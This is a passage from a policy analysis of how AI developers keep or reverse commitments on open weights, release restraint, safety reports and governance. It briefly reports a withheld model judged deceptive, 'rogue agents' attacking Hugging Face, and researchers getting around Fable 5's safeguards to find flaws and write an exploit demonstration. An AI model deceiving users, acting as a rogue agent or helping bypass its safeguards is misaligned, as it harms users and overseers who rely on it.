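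The two positions are consistent if Anthropic objects to long pauses but not to short ones. That distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the case for removing the whole promise. If the company could wait six weeks in November without being obliged to, it could probably have promised in February to wait that long when a safeguard was missing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions are evidence that their leaders are willing to give up at least a few weeks or some sales for safety. They are little evidence of what those leaders will do when they have to give up much more. Customers and governments also can't rely on voluntary restraint the way they could rely on a rule. If OpenAI's next model is just as deceptive as GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could release it without breaking a promise.

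In Kenneth Shepsle's terms, this restraint has motivational credibility but very little imperative credibility. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a bigger promise than the one Anthropic withdrew in February, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and no test result would oblige them to change their minds.

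Amodei wants firmer rules, as long as they bind everyone, and hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In November, Ortutay reports, Amodei proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This is very close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 to do on its own.

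## What best explains the reversals?

Commercial circumstances explain most of the reversals on openness. Developers tended to close models once they could charge for them, and to publish models when competitors were already giving away similar ones. Evidence of danger explains several decisions to withhold a particular model. Government intervention explains little besides the sudden restrictions of June 2026, and changes of leadership explain the least.

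A developer's stated reasons aren't enough to show why it reversed a commitment, because a company that did so to earn more could usually find a public-spirited reason to give. But the possible explanations lead to different predictions, which the table lists.

| Explanation | When the policy should change | Which models the developer should close | When the old policy should return |
|---|---|---|---|
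| The model became too valuable | When the developer starts selling access | Its best ones, whatever their risks | For each model, once the developer has a better one |
| Rivals moved | Soon after a competitor's launch | Those with no free equivalent | When competitors give away similar models |
| New evidence of danger appeared | After a test result or an incident | Those with the dangerous ability, even if they would earn little | When safeguards improve or the fear proves wrong |
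| Governments intervened | On the date of an order or request | Those that worry officials | When officials lift the restriction |
| Leaders or their beliefs changed | After a new leader arrives or an old one changes their mind | All of them, including small ones | Only if leaders or beliefs change again |

### Why a company would give a model away

Giving away an expensive model can be good business if the company earns its money elsewhere. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that a company gains when the products people use alongside its own become cheap.

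Suppose a competitor charges $10 for usage that costs $2 to provide. If Meta publishes a model that is nearly as good, any hosting company can offer it, and competition between hosts will push the price down towards $2. The competitor must then cut its price or lose customers. The lower price doesn't hurt Meta as long as it doesn't sell access itself, a condition Zuckerberg stressed in his 2024 letter on open source.

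The letter also gave a defensive reason. Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones, and Zuckerberg resented the limits Apple put on them. If a competitor's closed model became the standard, Meta might end up in the same position.

Open weights also attract developers, whose work the company can use. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West give the example of PyTorch, a set of AI-building tools that Meta created and published. When outsiders build with the same tools as Meta, the company can easily adopt their improvements and hire people who already know its systems.

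The paper's main argument is that openness lets people inspect, use and adapt a model but doesn't give them the computing power, data or labour to build a competing one. A company can therefore open a model without creating many new competitors, and can close the next one with little fear that outsiders will continue the work without it. DeepSeek's success soon afterwards suggests that the paper somewhat underestimated how many companies could compete, though DeepSeek had substantial computing power.

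Finally, a company that has fallen behind has few sales to lose and can win attention by giving its model away. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta's shares had also fallen about 10 per cent that year, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

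### How far value and competition go

A model's value predicts well whether its developer will keep it closed. GPT-3 was the first flagship model OpenAI had for sale and the first whose weights it refused to publish, though it continued to publish models that mattered less to its revenue. Meta, xAI and Alibaba have each published the weights of some models while keeping their most advanced one closed.

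This explanation also accounts for Meta's change of mind better than Zuckerberg's remarks do. Meta now offers developers access to its models through its API. Axios reports that Zuckerberg's August 2026 plan includes paid versions of Meta's AI tools, with an auction to set the price of computing power. If Meta sells access, a free copy of its best model draws customers away from Meta as well as from its competitors, so the main business reason in the 2024 letter no longer holds for that model.

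But a forecast based on value alone would have been wrong. In late July 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argued that Muse Spark was unlikely to become open soon, because frontier models are so expensive and investors want a return. About two weeks later, Meta promised to publish a version of it, and it did so in October, although training was still expensive.

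Meta's competitors had changed, though. Reuters reported that by August, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had models that rivalled the top American systems. Zuckerberg presented Meta's return as an answer to them. OpenAI changed direction in January 2025, only eleven days after DeepSeek published R1.

Competition is an unreliable explanation because companies cite it for opposite decisions. Zuckerberg worried in 2025 that open models mainly helped competitors, but in 2026 he wanted open models to beat those competitors. Meta was also behind when it closed its flagship model in April 2026, even though a company should be most willing to publish when it is trying to catch up.

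The two explanations work better together. A developer gives away models up to roughly the level that competitors already give away, and charges for anything better. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark Open both fit this pattern, since neither offered users much that they couldn't already get from a Chinese company.

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't fit this pattern, because they have published models that were better than anything else available for free. They may have had less to lose by publishing, since many foreign businesses would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company's servers but will run a Chinese model on their own. Hugging Face ran one on its own servers while defending itself against OpenAI's rogue agents, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. This explanation is plausible, but it means the pattern depends on how easily a company can sell access as well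 as on how good its model is.

Competition explains the weakening of restraint promises more directly. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because its competitors probably wouldn't pause, and OpenAI's exception mentions other developers' releases. Both companies were responding to what they expected competitors to do rather than to a particular launch.

### Danger and changes of mind

New evidence of danger explains decisions about single models well. With GPT-2, GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos, the timing of the decision followed the evidence, and the developer released that model or a later one when it thought the problem had eased.

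Danger explains changes of policy much less well. Anthropic removed its promise to pause when it was finding it harder to rule out dangerous abilities, which is when such a promise should have been most useful. There is also no sign that a new test result prompted Zuckerberg's more cautious tone on open weights in July 2025.

Changes of leadership explain the reversals poorly, although a few of the dates match. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, two months before OpenAI warned of more secrecy in its Charter, but he had agreed to that plan in 2016. Meta switched to a closed flagship model after Wang arrived to run its new AI unit, but the same unit later published Muse Spark Open, and Zuckerberg was in charge of Meta throughout.

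A change of belief is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't see it. By July 2023, when Meta opened Llama 2, OpenAI had decided that open source was "just not wise", a phrase quoted in the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023). Sutskever, who held this view most firmly, left OpenAI in May 2024, and Altman disowned the old strategy eight months later. OpenAI then published gpt-oss, which was better at reasoning than the original GPT-4, a model whose size it had refused to disclose in 2023. If OpenAI's leaders had believed that publishing a model that good was unwise, they had changed their minds by 2025, when others were already publishing comparable models.

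### What Washington did in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government changed release plans at two companies. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, partly using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that its section on the framework did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

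A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group doing defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

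The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those other public models pose.

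OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for about 20 government-approved partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" but accepted it as the best route to a wider launch within weeks.

The government lifted these restrictions quickly. It let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and removed the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations, though Anthropic had never meant to offer it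 to everyone.

Government intervention predicts these events almost perfectly. The restrictions began with official orders and requests, applied to models that were good at hacking, and eased when officials were satisfied. But government intervention doesn't explain the reversals on openness well. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged open weights in July 2025, a week before Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about them.

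Some critics think the government now has a lasting veto over releases. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics. The government may have kept to the text of the order, since the order's disclaimer covers only its own section and the export controls rested on other powers. But developers still have good reason to fear what will happen if they don't volunteer their models for testing.

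*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the administration had finished the framework in August but not published it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know which models it covers. An American developer's ability to launch a powerful model on a promised date may therefore depend on how officials apply unpublished rules. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order to withdraw the model three days later would have come too late.

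### When a safety reason is sincere

There is a good case that developers mean what they say about safety. Sutskever argued for less openness in January 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited access to Mythos. A leader can also want both to prevent harm and to make money.

The commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same decision. A model that is better at writing software for customers is often better at breaking into software too. A developer's decision to keep its best model's weights private is therefore not evidence of bad faith.

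Cases in which safety and commercial motives would lead to different decisions are more informative. A developer that is sincere about safety should hold back a dangerous model even if selling it would earn little, and should have no safety objection to publishing a valuable model that is harmless. Anyone can now download models far stronger than GPT-3, so publishing its weights would add very little danger, but OpenAI has kept them private. This is only weak evidence that safety was a pretext, because OpenAI may have other reasons, such as the risk that the weights would help copyright holders show which texts it trained on.

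It also helps if a developer says in advance what evidence would change its decision. OpenAI came fairly close to this when it tested gpt-oss against the threshold in its own framework before publishing the model. Meta has said much less about why safety ruled out publishing Muse Spark in April but not in October. It reported that the open version met its thresholds for release. If it also published the April version's results on the same tests, outsiders could judge whether the extra safety training made the difference.

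Internal documents would be the best evidence, particularly those that predate the public explanation. Without a lawsuit, the public might never have seen Sutskever's email.

### Software companies that closed their code

Software companies have a longer record of the same kind of reversal. Between 2018 and 2024, four well-known companies stopped using open-source licences for their main products. Products such as databases were not considered too dangerous to publish, so these cases show that commercial pressure can cause a reversal without any safety concern.

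| Company | What it changed | What others built | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Replaced an open-source licence with its own, stricter one in October 2018 | Amazon launched a compatible service, DocumentDB, in January 2019 | Kept the new licence |
| Elastic | Dropped the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in January 2021 | Amazon led a fork, OpenSearch | Added an open-source option in August 2024 |
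| HashiCorp | Moved Terraform and other tools to a restrictive licence in August 2023 | Smaller companies started a fork, OpenTofu | Kept the new licence, and IBM bought the company |
| Redis | Dropped the permissive BSD licence in March 2024 | Amazon, Google and others backed a fork, Valkey | Added an open-source option in May 2025 |

A fork is a separate version that other people develop from the last code they could freely use. Most of these companies worried that cloud providers such as Amazon could sell the free software as a hosted service and leave the original company to pay most of the programmers. MongoDB's new licence requires anyone who sells the software as a service to publish the code for the whole service, which few cloud providers would do. HashiCorp's licence bars competing products, but each version becomes open source after four years.

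Two of the companies had promised not to change their licences. In 2018 Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote that the company had not changed the licence of its Apache code "and we never will". Redis Labs, now called Redis, said the same year that the core of the Redis software would always keep its BSD licence. These promises were much firmer than anything in Meta's 2024 letter. Elastic kept its promise for about three years and Redis for less than six.

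The companies may have gained little from changing their licences. Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk found no clear link between dropping an open-source licence and better financial results (*Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes*, 2024). It is hard to know how the companies would have done if they had kept their open-source licences, but these results give little reason to think they had no choice.

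Elastic returned to an open-source licence after its circumstances changed. Banon said in 2024 that Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and that customers mostly no longer confused the two products. Redis returned to one a little over a year after the split, when several large cloud companies were supporting Valkey. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had also rejoined the company and argued for an open-source licence, so his return probably played some part.

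Both returns were partial. Elastic and Redis now offer the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires a company to share its changes if it modifies the software and offers it over a network. Their old licences did not require this. OpenSearch and Valkey also continued, so neither company regained the position it had given up.

### What a fork can't do for a model

People who downloaded Llama can keep using it under its original terms, just as Redis users can with old versions. Hosting causes the same conflict in AI as in other software. Meta demands that large companies hosting Muse Spark Open make a deal with it, which is close to what MongoDB and Elastic wanted from Amazon.

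The big difference is the cost of a successor. Programmers can improve a fork a little at a time, and OpenTofu had a stable release within five months of HashiCorp's change. Its backers pledged about 18 full-time developers for five years. Assuming $250,000 per developer, that would be $4.5 million a year, while training one leading AI model costs hundreds of millions. People who have an old model's weights can adapt it to new tasks, but turning it into the next generation would cost far more than maintaining Terraform.

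Outsiders can reduce this cost through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports. But someone still has to build the stronger model, and its owner may forbid distillation or try to block it. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models.

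Developers who lose their supplier of open weights are therefore more likely to switch to another company's model than to continue the old one themselves. Switching has been fairly easy while Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models. The ability to switch puts some pressure on Meta, but only as long as somebody else is willing to pay for training and give away the result. By contrast, Amazon and Google had their own reasons to maintain forks of Elastic's and Redis's software, and could do so without either company's help.

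A developer that closes its models also loses less outside help than a software company does. Outsiders wrote part of Redis itself, and they could take their work to Valkey. Outsiders who work on AI models mostly build tools around the weights, and these tools work with many companies' models. The program llama.cpp, which lets people run models on ordinary computers, began in 2023 as a way to run Meta's first LLaMA. It was still available when Meta returned to open releases in October 2026, and it could run Muse Spark Open from the first day.

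## How often do developers keep their commitments?

Nobody has worked out how often AI developers keep their release commitments. The closest attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found public evidence that 16 companies had done, on average, 53 per cent of what they promised. That figure depends on what the companies chose to publish about themselves, so their real record could be better or worse.

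### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-made images and sound. They also promised to publish reports on their models, study the risks to society and work on problems such as climate change.

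Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. They then searched each company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 on an item if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they fell short or the researchers found none. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

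One item is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions such a programme. OpenAI scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one. OpenAI may well have had a programme it didn't describe, and Anthropic didn't have to show that its programme worked.

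OpenAI had the highest total, with 25 of the 30 items (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple was last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on protecting weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The paper's detailed table gives 23 per cent and ten zeros, because Palantir receives full marks there on the grounds that it doesn't develop frontier models.) The low scores don't show that the weights were easy to steal, since companies have good reason not to reveal their security measures to potential thieves.

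The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling images and sound, but companies whose models produce neither got full marks automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points from this rule. Without those four items, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent.

The result on public reports, where the average was 64 per cent, is the most useful for judging release commitments. This was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, so a missing document is much better evidence of a broken promise here than elsewhere. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five reported safety tests that met the researchers' standard. Nvidia, for example, had published some safety results but lost the point because none covered chemical, biological or nuclear dangers.

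### Transparency fell in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' transparency on 100 items, from the sources of their training data to their risk tests and rules for users. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

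Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the items in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In 2024 they asked every company to submit a report, which led companies to disclose new information on 16.6 items on average. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, submitted nothing, so the researchers looked for the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

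Still, some of the falls are too large to dismiss. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was much higher than in 2023.

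Few of these changes broke a promise, because the index covers many facts that companies never promised to publish. The changes should still worry anyone who relies on a company's reports, because a company can disclose much less from one year to the next without revising any commitment.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, gave seven experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. The experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

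The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and called companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This fits the record of restraint promises, but the institute's grades don't measure whether companies keep them. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. By the summer the grade had risen to a B−, even though Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known commitment, the promise to pause, in between. The experts may have thought the new framework was better in other ways, and the institute did urge Anthropic to restore the promise.

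The institute has also blurred the difference between keeping a promise and meeting a standard. Its announcement of the winter results was headlined *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), but according to the text, the companies fell far short of "emerging global standards". These are different failures, because a company that promised very little can keep every promise and still be unsafe.

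### Who published a safety framework

It is much easier to check whether a company published a document. The companies that signed up in Seoul promised to publish their frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, ten months after the original deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

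METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published nothing, including Mistral, Inflection AI and the Chinese developer MiniMax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute was still asking Mistral for a full framework in July 2026.

Fewer companies pass a stricter test. In February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether the original sixteen signatories had kept each part of the Seoul promise, such as setting thresholds for intolerable risk. It found that most, including Meta and xAI, had failed on at least one part. Meta had published a framework by then, which would be enough to pass the simple test.

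### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, advertising it as better than its competitors "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google meant to collect feedback from a limited release first and would publish the card when it launched the finished product.

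That explanation was weak because Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If a developer can postpone its duties by calling a product experimental, it can decide when its promise begins to apply.

Google published an eight-page model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at hacking and some other dangerous tasks, though not yet at a dangerous level. People would have wanted these results before they started using the model.

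Google's critics had good reason to think it had broken its word. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points out that in 2023 Google promised the White House a report on every major release that advanced the state of the art, including the results of tests "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Google made similar promises to the G7 governments and in Seoul.

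But none of the quoted promises gave a deadline. Google could therefore argue that it had kept them all by 28 April, and it did tell TIME in August that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". This reading is probably correct, but it would make the promises nearly useless, since a report on whether a model is fit to release is most valuable before the release. A deadline of a month after launch might be sensible if it gave staff time to write a better report and they had finished the tests before launch, but Google would have had to announce that deadline in advance.

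Google's handling of outside tests is harder to defend. In Seoul, it promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models, but it didn't answer Fortune's question about this in April. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter of 29 August in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises. Google then told TIME that it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute and three named companies. The institute received it only after the public release, so its tests couldn't have influenced the decision to launch.

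Google also narrowed what people could expect. It said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", according to Fortune. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, worried that Google might stop reporting separately on versions retrained for tasks such as coding.

### GPT-4.1 gets no system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. AllSides (2025) reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. When OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT in May, it defended the lack of a system card by saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities, such as sound or video, and no new ways of interacting with the model (TechCrunch, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

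People often mention GPT-4.1 alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI has the better excuse. The White House commitments it signed in July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was better than some of OpenAI's earlier models, particularly at programming, but OpenAI never presented it as the best model in the industry, while Google did make that claim for Gemini.

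OpenAI therefore probably broke no promise, but it disappointed people who reasonably expected a card with every new model because OpenAI usually published one. Under the exception, a company could also release a series of models just below the frontier and never report on any of them. A clearer promise would cover every model with more than a certain number of users, whatever its abilities.

### Were reports on time in 2026?

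By 2026, the leading developers were publishing reports on most of their important models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection, has cards for 24 models from 2026, made by nine developers. It gives only a month for each, so it can't show which cards were late, and it omits any model without a card.

The available dates show a mixed record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day of the launch, and includes tests by the AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. Meta published its main safety report on Muse Spark 20 days after releasing the model. The table adds some well-known cases from 2025.

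| Model | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card after 22 days, fuller results after 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Main report dated 20 days later |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day |

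A rate calculated from this table would be unreliable, since most of the cases from 2025 became well known only because the report was late or missing.

A report published on time can also leave out something the developer promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which California's Senate Bill 53 requires. In it, OpenAI said it would rate each new model from one to three in four areas of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no such ratings for GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of it, or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, which noticed the omissions, accused OpenAI of three violations of the law.

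OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed out that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the older framework has no category for loss of control. The Astra card contains much relevant evidence, including tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users. But OpenAI also promised a rating, and a reader can't easily work one out from dozens of pages of test results. Unless OpenAI published the ratings elsewhere, the omission looks like a breach of its written commitment, and a clearer one than Google's late card.

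### Why compliance scores mislead

Most of these scores measure disclosure, so a careless company with a good communications team may outscore a careful one that publishes little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that companies report regularly on how they have carried out each commitment, in a form that others can verify. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page makes checking easier, but it is the company's own account, and outsiders would need something like an audit to confirm it.

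Vague promises also raise the scores, because almost any activity can satisfy them. One White House item was simply to protect children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers deliberately gave credit for any constructive step, which was probably the only fair way to score such a vague promise.

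Counting documents has a similar weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6 per cent had a model card, but only 75.2 per cent had any safety-specific fields. Even those fields may not have been filled in well.

Lists of broken promises have the opposite bias, because campaigners and journalists look for failures and have little reason to cover a report that arrives on time. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) covers OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Decisions like this don't belong on a list of broken promises, and they wouldn't raise a compliance rate either if no promise required them.

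The most serious problem with an overall rate is that it includes many promises that developers never had a reason to break. Suppose a group of developers makes 100 promises and later has a reason to break 20 of them. If the developers keep eight of those 20 and all of the other 80, their overall rate is 88 per cent, but they kept only 40 per cent of the promises they had a reason to break.

Revisions can make the record look even better. If the developers withdraw ten of the 12 promises they would have broken, just before those promises fall due, they will have kept 88 of the remaining 90, or 98 per cent. That includes eight of the ten remaining promises that were expensive to keep, but nobody who relied on the promises is better off. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause would disappear from the record in the same way.

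### What a proper rate would need

To calculate properly how often developers keep their commitments, researchers would first need a complete list of commitments, with the exact text and date of each version. They would then have to list every occasion on which a commitment applied. For a disclosure promise, this means every launch the promise covers, including launches nobody complained about.

This would be laborious but feasible. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* uses a list of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 to measure how often companies delayed models in Europe. Someone could add the date of each safety report to a similar list and compare it with what the company had promised at the time. Promises of restraint are harder to check, because outsiders may never learn that a model crossed a threshold inside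 the company.

The researchers would also need to record how each case ended. A late report is less serious than a missing one, and promises that a developer withdrew before they were due should be counted separately from those it kept. The researchers should exclude promises too vague to break from the rate but report how many there were, so that a company can't improve its record by writing vaguely.

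Finally, someone would have to estimate how hard each promise was to keep, ideally before knowing whether the developer had kept it. A rough scale would do, such as whether keeping the promise meant publishing embarrassing results, delaying a launch by more than a month or giving up a major source of revenue. Few promises would rank as very hard to keep. If a company had only five such cases, a single breach would change the share it kept by 20 percentage points, so describing the cases one by one would be more honest than publishing a percentage.

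## Can a charter, a nonprofit or a trust hold a company to its word?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a public purpose into their governance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on whoever runs the company. These arrangements mostly determine who chooses the directors, and few of them mention releases. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit comes closest to deciding releases, since it can order the company to hold a model back, but it is never required to.

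### The legal weight of OpenAI's Charter

The Charter OpenAI published in 2018 is a statement on its website, not a contract. It is also separate from the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a Delaware company and sets out its purpose. In the Charter, OpenAI warned that it would publish less research and made an unusual promise of restraint. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Keeping this promise could mean giving up most of its business, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify, so it will probably never have to.

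The Charter gained a little legal force in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure. OpenAI agreed to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It also agreed to publish the Charter, under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). But the memorandum identifies the Charter by the address of a web page, which OpenAI can edit. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to move its headquarters out of the state, but doesn't require notice before it rewrites the Charter.

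### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

From 2019 to 2025, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit company. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts.

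The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, who could work elsewhere. Many of them also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, which the crisis put at risk. Staff can stop a reckless release by threatening to resign, but at OpenAI their threat protected the chief executive from the board, whose job was to hold him to the mission.

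A nonprofit board may not always lose. OpenAI's directors gave employees almost no explanation, and they weren't trying to stop a particular model. A board that blocked a dangerous release and published the test results might keep much more support. But it would have to know about the release beforehand, and Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Critics concluded that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company only on paper. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Dismissing Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but successful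 attempts are hard to find.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two state officials could object because OpenAI was a charity, and charities must use their assets for their stated purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity".

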